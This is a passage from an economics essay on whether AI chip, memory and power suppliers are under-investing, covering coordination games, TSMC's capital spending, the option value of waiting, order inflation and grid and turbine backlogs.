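A simple game shows the waiting in these models without their other features. A chip factory and a data-centre developer each decide whether to invest. If both invest, each gains 4. A firm that invests alone loses 3, and a firm that does not invest gets 0.

| | Developer invests | Developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory invests** | 4, 4 | −3, 0 |
| **Factory waits** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

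Let p be the probability that the factory's owner gives to the developer investing. The owner's expected gain from investing is

4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3

which is more than 0 when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. The developer does the same sum. If both firms are 60% confident, both invest and each gains 4. If both are 30% confident, neither invests, and the low estimates turn out to be right.

Now suppose there are six firms, supplying logic, memory, packaging, servers, buildings and power, and the payoff comes only if all six invest. Each firm needs the chance that the other five all invest to exceed 3/7. If it gives each of them the same probability and treats them as independent, it needs

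p⁵ > 3/7, so p > (3/7)^(1/5) ≈ 0.84

If a firm is 80% sure that each of the five others will invest, the chance that all five do is only 33%, and the firm expects to lose 0.7 by investing. At 90%, the chance is 59%, and it expects to gain 1.1. A long supply chain can therefore stall even when each firm in it thinks each of the others will probably build.

The 84% figure is too high for companies that read the same forecasts and watch the same customers, because they tend to be confident or nervous together. If the other five were certain to make the same choice, 43% would be enough again.

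The order of moves matters even more. In the two-firm game, suppose the factory's owner invests first and the developer can see the factory being built. The developer will then choose a payoff of 4 over 0. The factory's owner knows this, so both invest. Murphy and colleagues mention this objection, which they take from Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, but still think the simultaneous version captures what matters in industrialisation. That is plausible for thousands of small firms in a poor country.

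Coordination failure is less plausible for AI chips. A fab takes much longer to build than a data centre, so developers can see the fab under construction before they commit to building data centres. Investors in two slow projects, such as a fab and a new power line, cannot wait for each other in this way. Even so, if a chipmaker with a few large and visible customers hesitates, its main worry is probably whether the gain of 4 exists.

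### Four reasons not to build

People often put all underinvestment down to coordination failure, but a supplier may hold back for at least four reasons, which need different remedies.

In the game, the factory's owner holds back because they aren't sure the data centres will be built. The factory would be profitable if they were, so a believable signal that everyone else is building would be enough to change the owner's mind, without any payment. Announcements alone may not be believable, though. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon pointed out in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* that when chips are scarce, customers order more than they need from several suppliers at once. A long order book can therefore shrink once deliveries speed up.

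Hold-up is the risk that after a firm makes an investment useful mainly to one partner, that partner will demand better terms. Suppose a packaging line built for one customer's chip costs 10, and the customer has promised to pay 13. If nobody else would pay more than 5 for the line's output, the customer can offer 6 once the line is built, and the owner will have to accept and lose 4. An owner who expects this won't build the line, even if the customer is certain to want the chips.

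Murphy and colleagues kept hold-up out of their model by assuming that the railway could fix its fee before the factories were built. Otherwise, it could have waited until they were built and then charged them everything they earned. In AI, the owner of a power line to a single remote data centre faces this risk. The owner of a leading-edge fab faces much less of it, because the fab can also make chips for phones. TSMC's customers are more exposed to TSMC than it is to them, because they need years to move a chip design to another manufacturer.

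The builder can also bear the losses while customers get much of the gain. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and brings in $28 billion if demand holds up, but only $4 billion if it collapses. The owner gains $8 billion or loses $16 billion, so it expects a profit only if the chance of strong demand is above two-thirds. Customers would gain another $12 billion from the extra chips if demand holds up. When their gains are included, the fab is worth building if the chance of strong demand is above about 44%. If that chance is 55%, the owner expects to lose $2.8 billion and customers expect to gain $6.6 billion.

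The customers could cover the owner's expected loss and still come out ahead. But each would rather another customer paid, since a fab that relieves the shortage helps them all. Rosenstein-Rodan noticed the same problem with training workers, who can take their skills to another employer, and wrote that "there are no mortgages on workers".

A dominant supplier may also earn more when its product is scarce. If it sells 10 units at a price of 10, and each costs 4 to make, its profit is 60. If selling 12 units pushes the price down to 8.5, its profit falls to 54. It will keep output at 10 even if it knows exactly how much its customers want and trusts them completely.

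Only doubt about others is a coordination failure in the strict sense, in which there are two equilibria and everyone would choose the better one if they expected others to do the same. Hold-up and uncaptured gains fit a looser definition, in which everyone would gain if they could commit to acting together, but solving them takes an enforceable contract or a payment. Profitable scarcity is market power. Its remedies are competition, regulation or customers who pay for more output, and greater confidence among investors would not reduce it.

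### Thompson's case against TSMC

*TSMC Risk*, published by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery in January 2026, is the best-known argument that one supplier's caution is holding back AI. In the previous round of earnings calls, executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all described more demand for AI computing than they could serve. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had just said that his customers' customers considered chips a bigger problem than power. Thompson traced the shortage to TSMC's budgets. TSMC raised capital spending sharply in 2021, after the pandemic chip shortage and amid hopes for 5G phones, and then left it roughly flat, with small cuts in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the cuts coincided with the start of the AI boom. Because a fab takes years to build, the lack of investment led to a shortage of chips in 2025 and 2026.

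TSMC's accounts make the pattern look stronger when set against its sales.

| Year | Capital spending ($bn) | Sales ($bn) | Spending as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 69.3 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122.4 | 33% |
| 2026 (budget and forecast) | 60–64 | about 176 | 34–36% |

TSMC's spending on new capacity rose 37% in 2025, in line with its sales. This spending took about half of its revenue in 2021 and 2022 and has taken about a third since 2024. The large increases of the past two years therefore come from reinvesting a steady share of fast-growing revenue, rather than from building ahead of demand as TSMC did in 2021.

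The table also helps explain the cuts. Sales fell in 2023, when TSMC first reduced its spending. Even in 2024, AI chips used less than 0.2% of the wafers started worldwide, according to the analyst Ben Bajarin in Tom's Hardware. Their share of advanced logic wafers was far larger, but most of those wafers went to other products. An executive planning new fabs in 2023 could reasonably have given more weight to demand for phones and PCs than to demand for AI.

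Thompson does not accuse TSMC of acting foolishly. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are in its buildings and machines, so they continue when orders stop. Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about the $52–56 billion then planned for 2026 and that careless spending would be "a big disaster". Thompson calls this "extremely rational". (Whether waiting has a value of its own is a separate question.)

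He objects that if TSMC builds too little, it loses some sales, but its customers lose the revenue from every service they cannot offer for lack of chips. He thinks these losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade. This risk is harder to see than the risk of an empty factory because lost revenue doesn't bankrupt anyone.

Of the four causes, Thompson is describing uncaptured gains. He does not suggest that TSMC fears its customers will fail to build data centres, and he does not accuse it of creating scarcity to raise its prices. His case is therefore more about who bears a loss than about coordination in the strict sense. This explains why he thinks pleading with TSMC is pointless, because its customers are asking it to take back a risk it has already declined.

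He wants the customers to build up TSMC's competitors, above all Samsung and Intel. TSMC would invest more if it expected a rival to take the business it turned away, and the rival's fabs would add to total capacity. The obstacle is that Samsung and Intel lack orders from these same customers. A chip designer that moves to Intel spends years adapting its product to a new process that may turn out worse than TSMC's, and risks falling behind competitors that stayed with TSMC. Intel has said it needs a large outside customer to earn an acceptable return on its investment.

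The relationship between Intel and the chip designers resembles the two-firm game more closely than TSMC's relationship with its customers does. Each side would do well if the other committed first. But confidence alone would not solve the problem, because here too a firm that invested would not capture all the gains. If Nvidia spent heavily to make Intel a good manufacturer and TSMC responded by expanding, AMD and Google would get more chips without paying anything, so each designer would prefer that a competitor make the investment.

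### TSMC's record since January

TSMC has since raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, so the increase over 2025 will be about 50% at the midpoint instead of the 32% Thompson calculated. Its nearly 20 projects are 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six fabs abroad. Wei said that TSMC usually stops adding much capacity to a generation of chips once it reaches its target, but that it was making an exception for 3-nanometre chips because customers wanted more than it had expected (NOWnews). Capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, should more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

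The shortage has continued all the same. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reported that TSMC's managers said on the October earnings call that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. They had already allowed for their customers' finances, construction schedules and power supplies. They also said that TSMC's total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Most of the growth from now on will be in advanced chips, where it can be much faster.

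The October forecast of tight supply in 2027 supports Thompson's account of the past, in which low spending from 2022 to 2024 led to the present shortage. It cannot show that TSMC is still investing too little, because TSMC had largely determined supply for 2027 by the end of 2025. Wei explained in January that spending in 2026 would add almost no chips that year and only a few in 2027, with the large increases coming in 2028 and 2029.

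The customers' budgets are better evidence on that point. Thompson had warned that TSMC's spending was growing more slowly than theirs, and the difference is still large. According to figures *Fortune* published in October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion between them in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, an increase of about 80%. Not all of that money goes on chips, and some of the increase reflects higher prices, but it is still well above TSMC's 50%.

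TSMC also held its budget steady in October while raising its forecast for sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44%. Wei said TSMC was still planning prudently for 2027 because higher component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer markets, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports that analysts expect TSMC to spend more in 2027, with an average forecast of $75 billion and higher forecasts from Goldman Sachs ($85 billion) and UBS ($90 billion).

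Caution may no longer be the only limit on TSMC's spending. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $13.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach the bottom of its range for the year, it has to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third. Its managers also said the supply of chipmaking equipment was still tight. If toolmakers cannot deliver faster, bolder spending would get TSMC into their queue earlier but would not give it many more machines next year.

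The evidence that TSMC profits from scarcity is mixed. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 56.1% in 2024 to 59.9% in 2025, according to SemiWiki, and reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 before slipping to 66.4% in the third. Margins would rise if a supplier deliberately restricted output, but also if its factories were running at full capacity. TSMC attributed the second-quarter rise mainly to lower costs and slightly fuller factories, and said that its overseas fabs had reduced the margin. It is still building more of those fabs, which it would have little reason to do if it mainly wanted to keep chips scarce. However, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported that suppliers in TSMC's own chain heard an increasingly open assertion of bargaining power on the October call.

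Thompson's diagnosis has held up better than his remedy. He argued that only competition would motivate TSMC to take on more risk, yet TSMC raised its budget by about $8 billion while he and others still regarded Samsung and Intel as unproven alternatives. Strong orders and high profits seem to have been enough. His defenders can point to Wei's remark in October that TSMC would not "leave food on the table for others", which suggests that he is thinking about rivals. They might also point to the Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans in Texas. A customer that builds its own fab follows the logic of the Tube line, because it collects both the gains from the extra chips and the profit on making them.

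Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran any such plant. Musk said that TSMC might sublease part of the site, "but nothing more than that".

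## The view that suppliers are right to be cautious

Ben Thompson accepts that caution makes sense for TSMC but objects to its effect on TSMC's customers. A fuller defence of slow expansion starts from the fact that a supplier can build now or wait until next year, when it will know more about demand. Because it can't recover the full cost of a half-empty fab, being able to wait has some value, which a forecast of average profit leaves out.

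### The value of deciding later

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It applies when an investment is hard to reverse, its payoff is uncertain and the investor can choose when to make it. Such an investor holds something like a financial option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a later date. Building uses up the option, so building now is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the option's value.

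Suppose a memory maker is considering a new plant. If it builds now, it earns 10 if demand stays strong, which has a probability of 0.6, and loses 12 if demand collapses:

build now = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

On average the plant makes money, so a simple calculation favours building it. But suppose the maker could wait a year, find out which way demand has gone, and build only if it is strong. It would miss a year of sales and earn 7 instead of 10, and it would lose nothing if demand collapsed:

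wait = 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.2

Waiting is better by 3. It costs the maker 3 in the good case and saves it 12 in the bad one.

With the same payoffs, if p is the probability of strong demand, building now is worth 22p − 12 and waiting is worth 7p. Building now is profitable on average when p is above about 55%, but it beats waiting only when p is above 80%. Between those two thresholds, a sensible maker postpones a plant that would be profitable on average, and an outsider could easily mistake the delay for coordination failure.

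Competition makes waiting less attractive. If a rival would win enough customers during the year to push the delayed plant's earnings below 2, the maker would do better to build at once. Customers could also change the decision by sharing the risk, but here they would have to cover more than 7.5 of the possible loss of 12.

A maker can sometimes avoid the choice between building outright and waiting by building in stages. Suppose it builds the shell of the plant now, at a cost of 2, and orders the expensive machines only if demand holds up. If that is quick enough to preserve the full gain of 10, the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, more than either alternative. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by a broker's technology chief, describes memory makers as expanding in this way.

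### Fibre, turbines and memory

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid optical fibre across the United States, encouraged by a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. K. G. Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but eightfold at the estimated one. By 2002, less than 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use, by common estimates. WorldCom's failure that year was the largest corporate bankruptcy of its time, as Mihir Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

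Power companies made a similar mistake with gas turbines. After several American states opened their electricity markets to competition and prices spiked, independent generating companies rushed to order turbines. The country added about 237 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and most of it came in the first half of the decade. Too many plants opened at about the same time, just as gas was becoming more expensive, and many produced less than half of what they could have. The power producers NRG Energy and Mirant went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine did in 2005.

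The memory makers' last glut is much more recent. In 2023 SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won, about $6 billion, as prices plunged and manufacturers cut production. Micron, Western Digital and Seagate also lost money that year, according to *AI Causing a Memory Shortage*, a *Wall Street Journal* column in Hindustan Times.

Gluts are so damaging in these industries because most of the costs come before the first sale. Suppose a memory chip costs 4 to make once the plant exists, and the maker needs another 6 per chip to pay for the plant. At a price of 12, it earns 2 on each chip. If a glut pushes the price down to 5, it loses 5 on each chip but keeps producing, because it would lose 6 by stopping. The surplus therefore lasts until demand catches up or a maker runs out of money. Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, expects the same of AI chips, which cost little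 to run once a company has bought them. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* quotes him as saying, "The moment you have overcapacity, pricing goes into freefall."

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often expansion ends in a glut. Gluts do recur in memory chips, however, and *Oops, we did it again! Memory Companies Investment Strategy* (Aasholm, 2024) describes a cycle of about four years in which sales boom or shrink but rarely grow moderately. Adding capacity to an existing fab takes two or three quarters, but building a new one takes years, so fabs approved in a boom tend to open in the next slump.

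Memory executives were acting on that experience in January 2026, when the shortage was already severe. The *Wall Street Journal* column cited forecasts that Sandisk, which makes flash storage, would raise its capital spending by 18% in a year when its revenue grew 44%. Its chief executive, David Goeckeler, suggested that buyers think about "commitments that are longer than three months at a time".

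The column also noted that memory companies' share prices had soared as supply tightened, which gave their managers another reason to hold back. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a supplier is holding back because it fears a glut or because it benefits from the shortage. Goeckeler's request is some evidence of fear, because a company that only wanted high prices would have little reason to ask for commitments that would let it expand.

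### Why orders exceed demand

In a shortage, a supplier's order book is a poor guide to demand, because buyers who expect to receive only part of what they order will order more than they need. Suppose buyers need 100 units in total, and a supplier that can make only 60 divides them in proportion to orders. Each buyer receives 60% of its order, so next time it orders 167 units for every 100 it needs. If all of them do this, total orders rise to 167, the supplier can fill only 36% of each order, and the buyers raise their orders again, to 278. Real demand is still 100, and the extra orders disappear when the supplier opens a new plant.

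Rasgon observes that chip buyers order from several suppliers at once, and data-centre developers do much the same when they apply for grid connections. Ordering like this has been expensive for suppliers before. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of stock in 2001 after orders from the telecom boom disappeared.

Orders can also swing without anyone exaggerating. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, but Procter & Gamble found that distributors' orders for them varied a good deal, and its own orders to suppliers varied even more. The company called this the bullwhip effect, and Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed its causes in 1997. Stocks are one cause. Suppose each company in a chain keeps one month's sales in stock, and final use rises from 100 to 110 and stays there.

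| Orders placed by | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of AI services | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Cloud company, for servers | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Server maker, for chips | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Chip designer, for memory | 100 | 180 | 60 |

In month 2 the cloud company needs 10 more servers to meet demand and 10 more for its stock, so it orders 120. The server maker sees its sales rise by 20, and orders 20 more chips to meet them and 20 more for stock. By the time the change reaches the memory maker, a 10% rise in use has become an 80% rise in orders, which then fall to well below where they started. Real companies smooth their orders more than this, and nobody can build up stocks of chips that are sold out. But the supplier furthest from the final user has the least reliable information about demand, and in AI that supplier's factories often take the longest to build.

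Some demand also depends on money from the suppliers themselves. According to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026), Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers that its own balance sheet supports. Their orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies that pay out of their own revenue, even though these developers may well use every chip. A memory maker further down the chain cannot easily tell the two kinds of order apart.

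### Many sellers, few buyers

On 31 October 2026, Sam Altman answered questions from about 50 Samsung executives at a training centre south of Seoul. 박 and 임 (2026), who obtained a record of the session, report in *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼… "장기적으론 수요 폭발* that he said some demand had been double counted. He also said that only OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were really driving large increases, so supply shocks and unsettled periods were possible.

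Altman explained the remark on 16 November in an interview with Reed Albergotti at an event run by the news organisation Semafor. The number of AI chip designers has grown, and many expect the same few customers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, to buy most of their chips. Altman said these designers all approach the same chip factories "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". He called the data-centre buildout itself solid, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Heroes have flaws’*.

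This can happen even when buyers do not exaggerate. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic will need 10 GW of chips between them in a given year, and four designers each plan to sell them 5 GW. Each plan is reasonable, since any one designer might well win half the business, but together the designers ask TSMC and the memory makers for enough to build 20 GW. The buyers have also made it easier to switch between designers. Anthropic says it manages chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as a single pool and sends each task wherever it runs best. Mint reports that OpenAI, already a customer of Nvidia and AMD, also intends to buy Google's chips.

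TSMC and SK hynix supply nearly all the AI chip designers, so their risk depends on total demand rather than on which designer wins. This is why TSMC checks on data centres instead of relying on designers' forecasts.

Altman's warning about double counting is more credible because OpenAI wants suppliers to expand, which gave him a reason not to mention it. In the same session, he told Samsung that the chip supply chain and data-centre infrastructure would be the biggest limits on AI for the next few years, and that the supply chain needed more investment. The warning and the call for investment apply to different periods. If he is right about how long the bumpy years will last, a fab that Samsung approves now would open after them and mainly serve the later demand he is confident about, but Samsung would still have to finance it during those years.

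The buyers face the same problem. In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company had not ordered far more computing power. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to $9–10 billion in 2025. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $1 trillion, while fivefold growth would bring it to about $250 billion. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing for the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*). A supplier that builds less than the most optimistic forecasts imply is therefore doing the same as its customers.

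### When memory supply might catch up

Forecasts for memory differed sharply in late 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* reports forecasts from the bank BNP Paribas and the research firm TrendForce. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports warnings from Micron and from SK Group, the parent of SK hynix. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* gives an estimate for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), originally from Nikkei Asia.

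| Forecaster | Type of memory | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | DRAM and NAND | Close to balance by mid-2027, a year earlier than it had projected |
| TrendForce | NAND | Contract prices fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 |
| TrendForce | Ordinary DRAM | Price rises slow, and may stop in the second half of 2027 |
| Micron | Memory generally | Supply "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |
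| SK Group's chairman | Memory generally | Output 20% behind demand until at least 2030 |
| Analysts cited by Nikkei Asia | HBM | Supply meets about 60% of demand at the end of 2027 |

Part of the disagreement arises because demand differs between products. Demand for HBM and server memory is still strong, while NAND is the weakest market. One reason is that Chinese cloud companies have cut their planned purchases of storage drives, partly because they cannot get enough AI chips to expand their servers.

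The forecasters also have different interests. Micron and SK hynix sell memory, so they benefit when customers expect a long shortage and book early. Micron told investors that it had no "line of sight to when supply and demand balance", but its order book is better evidence than its outlook, with more than 75% of shipments for its 2027 financial year already committed. BNP Paribas does not sell memory, but it has just moved its own forecast by a year. Aasholm predicted in May 2024 that SK hynix's new plant at Cheongju would open at a peak in 2026 and help cause the next slump. SK hynix has opened a plant there, and memory is still scarce.

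The forecast memory shortage is so small that a slight error in estimating demand could decide whether suppliers are right to be cautious. TrendForce estimates that DRAM supply will fall only 1–2% short of demand in 2026 and expects the gap to widen in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM*. Yet contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The 2026 shortage would vanish if buyers were overstating their needs by even 2%, but the estimate also leaves out demand that would return if prices fell, because high prices have already led some phone and computer makers to use less memory. A memory maker deciding whether to build a new fab has to predict supply and demand this precisely several years ahead, and some South Korean experts already expect a "flood of new supply" in 2029.

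### What an AI bust would leave behind

A glut can benefit society even when suppliers lose money. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that this happened with railways, electricity and telecoms. Companies were still using railway track from the 1880s in the 1920s. The power stations of the 1920s and 1930s lasted 40 to 50 years, although the collapse of Insull's companies cost investors more than $2 billion. Much of the fibre from the 1990s still carries internet traffic.

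The owners could not keep most of these gains. Railways charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who grew a more valuable crop kept the extra income. Utilities sold electricity at regulated rates and knew little about what factories did with it. Neither could take over farming or manufacturing.

Kshirsagar doubts that AI would leave so much behind, for two reasons. AI chips last only one to three years before they wear out or newer ones make them obsolete, so a bankrupt company's data centre would be of little use to a newcomer. Owners of AI infrastructure can also keep more of the gains, because they charge by use without regulated rates, can see which customers' products are succeeding, and already sell competing software. He sees open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as the main counterweight, and thinks they might be the most useful thing a bust left behind.

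If he is right about the chips, overbuilding would leave behind less of lasting value than it did with fibre, which strengthens the case for caution. But old chips might keep more value than he suggests. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.75 kilowatts with Epoch AI's allowance for servers and cooling. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. Someone who bought H100s for almost nothing after a bankruptcy could profitably rent them out at any price comfortably above that. Old chips would become worthless sooner in places short of electricity, because a new chip does more work with the same power.

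The argument also supports caution more strongly for companies that buy AI chips than for TSMC or a utility. Power lines, buildings and fabs last much longer than chips, so a glut of them would resemble the earlier gluts.

Kshirsagar's other reason has weakened. He describes OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate to Microsoft and Amazon, but both now get chips from several competing suppliers. If the owners of AI infrastructure do capture most of the gains, they are also more likely to earn enough to pay for it, which makes a bust less likely.

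### When everyone waits

Critics of slow expansion can accept all of this and still think that suppliers build too little. The memory maker in the earlier example compared only its own gains and losses. Suppose that, if demand is strong, its customers gain 8 from having the memory a year earlier. Building now is then worth 1.2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.0 to the maker and its customers together, while waiting is worth 4.2. Waiting is still the better choice for the maker alone, but it leaves the two sides worse off together. This is Thompson's uncaptured gain, and the value of waiting makes it harder to overcome, because building now has to be worth more to the maker than waiting, not just make a profit.

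Waiting also helps a supplier only if it learns something about demand. A memory maker that watches an AI company's sales for a year learns little if the company cannot get enough memory to serve its customers. Altman described a "very supply-constrained environment" in a podcast shortly before his visit to Samsung, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. During a shortage, sales are limited by what suppliers built, so they don't show how much users want. If every supplier waits for the others to reveal demand, each gives up a year of sales and is still almost as uncertain at the end.

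Companies sometimes cut back because they are short of cash, rather than to wait for better information. Aasholm's rule is that chipmakers need to invest the most when they have the least money, and they rarely manage it. In the last slump, the combined capital spending of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron fell below what they needed to maintain their existing plants, and only Samsung kept investing above that level. Dixit and Pindyck's argument can justify postponing a new fab, but it is a weaker defence of letting existing capacity decline because cash is short. The three companies also respond to the same prices, so they tend to cut back together and expand together once prices recover, which can produce a shortage in 2026 and a glut in 2029.

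Some investors see a bubble as a crude way to solve the coordination problem. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, the interviewer raised an argument from Byrne Hobart's book *Boom* that some technologies need many investments at once, and that bubbles make those investments happen together. Altman agreed, and listed electricity, buildings, power equipment, fab capacity and consumer demand as things that have to arrive together. The fibre buildout is an encouraging precedent, though WorldCom's shareholders lost money on it.

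A payment from customers would be cheaper. On average, building now rather than waiting leaves the memory maker worse off by 3 and its customers better off by 4.8, so any payment between those amounts would benefit both sides. The customers offering to pay for SK hynix's production lines appear to have made a similar calculation.

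## The view that building time and public consent set the limit

According to a fourth view of AI's shortages, electricity and construction would lag even if every investor agreed, because substations, transformers and turbines take years to make and install, and people who live nearby may refuse to have them. By contrast, a memory maker and its customers could agree on a payment and order machines the next day. Liu (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* that research firms at a chip-industry forum in October 2026 named the grid and the speed of construction among the main hurdles for American data centres. The largest data centres take less than two years to build, so a developer that breaks ground now could have a finished building in 2028 but no electricity for it until the 2030s.

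### From application to first power

The details vary by country, but a large data centre usually reaches the grid in five steps:

1. The developer secures land and applies to the local utility or, for a very large site, to the operator of the high-voltage network.
2. Engineers carry out a load study. They model whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra power at the busiest times, and what the network would need if they could not.
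3. The operator offers a connection date and terms. The developer accepts and puts up a financial guarantee.
4. The network company strengthens the grid, which may mean a new substation or a new line with its own permits.
5. The developer finishes the building, installs transformers to lower the voltage, and begins to draw power.

Projects in Britain wait up to eight years for a grid connection, according to techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*. The United States has no single figure because each region has its own procedure. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and the East Coast, now carries out three complete impact studies. It has proposed a single 12-month process that "should be twice as fast", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), which implies that the present studies take about two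 years before construction begins. PJM expects to open the new process to applicants in late November 2027, so the first results would come near the end of 2028.

A grid connection is also of little use unless power stations can supply it. PJM forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres would account for 30 GW of that growth.

### Turbines and transformers

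Until a few years ago, utilities bought nearly all the world's large gas turbines, but data centres now buy them too. Three manufacturers (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) say they receive more orders than they can fill, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) summarises a report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and others, which puts global orders at about 103 GW in 2025, up 72% in a year. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that factories can make 60–70 GW a year. At those rates, the backlog grows by about 38 GW a year, or seven months of production.

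Wood Mackenzie estimates that the average wait for a gas turbine rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, and one of its analysts puts the wait in the United States at six years. Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy quoted three years or more in August, when its backlog was near 70 GW. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months.

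GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog stood at 116 GW in July, when the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, has since told investors to expect at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, which would in effect sell the company out through 2032 (MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026)). Only about 90 GW of that would be firm orders, and most of the rest would be reservations of production slots, which are weaker evidence of demand.

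Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding. GE Vernova aims to make 30 GW a year by 2030, and the Italian firm Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, as Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. Forecasters disagree about whether this will be enough. Wood Mackenzie predicted in February that waits would start to shorten by 2027. The investment bank Jefferies expects worldwide capacity of 111 GW a year in 2030 but demand of 129 GW, in which case the backlog would keep growing.

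Some limits are physical. The Oak Ridge report lists shortages of workers in precision casting and repair, and supply problems with metals such as cobalt, hafnium and rhenium. Turbines installed around 2000, during the boom that ended in a glut, are also due for major overhauls, which take up capacity in the same workshops.

Turbine makers partly choose the size of their factories, though. GE Vernova's operating margin rose from 8.1% to 15.4% in a year, and its finance chief credited favourable prices and disciplined order-taking, among other things (dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026)). Strazik sees no need for additional capital to meet current demand. This caution may be sensible after the last glut, but it also keeps turbines expensive.

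Transformer production is growing on a similar timetable. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50% by 2030. GE Vernova bought the transformer maker Prolec in February, which did not in itself add to world supply, and expects its factories to produce materially more in 2028. Prices for GE Vernova's grid equipment are rising by a high single-digit percentage this year, compared with 10–20% for its gas turbines, so the shortage may be less severe for grid equipment than for turbines.

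### Why the British queue is so long

Contracted demand in Britain's grid connection queue rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. About 73 GW of it comes from some 315 data-centre projects. Britain's peak demand is 45 GW. Building every data centre in the queue would cost £693 billion, or 23% of a year's GDP.

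Few people expect that to happen. About 2 GW of data centres are connected to the grid now, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the connection queue, forecasts 8.7 GW in 2036 (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026, *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*).

The queue attracts weak projects because a place in it is cheap and valuable. An applicant pays little more than the cost of the studies and paperwork, while land with planning permission and a grid connection sells for much more than land without them. Some landowners and property firms apply with no intention of building a data centre, hoping to sell the site to someone who will. Ofgem describes a place as "only an option, but not an obligation" to build. Battery developers have responded to the same incentive. Between May 2024 and August 2025, they changed at least 9 GW of projects in the transmission queue to data centres.

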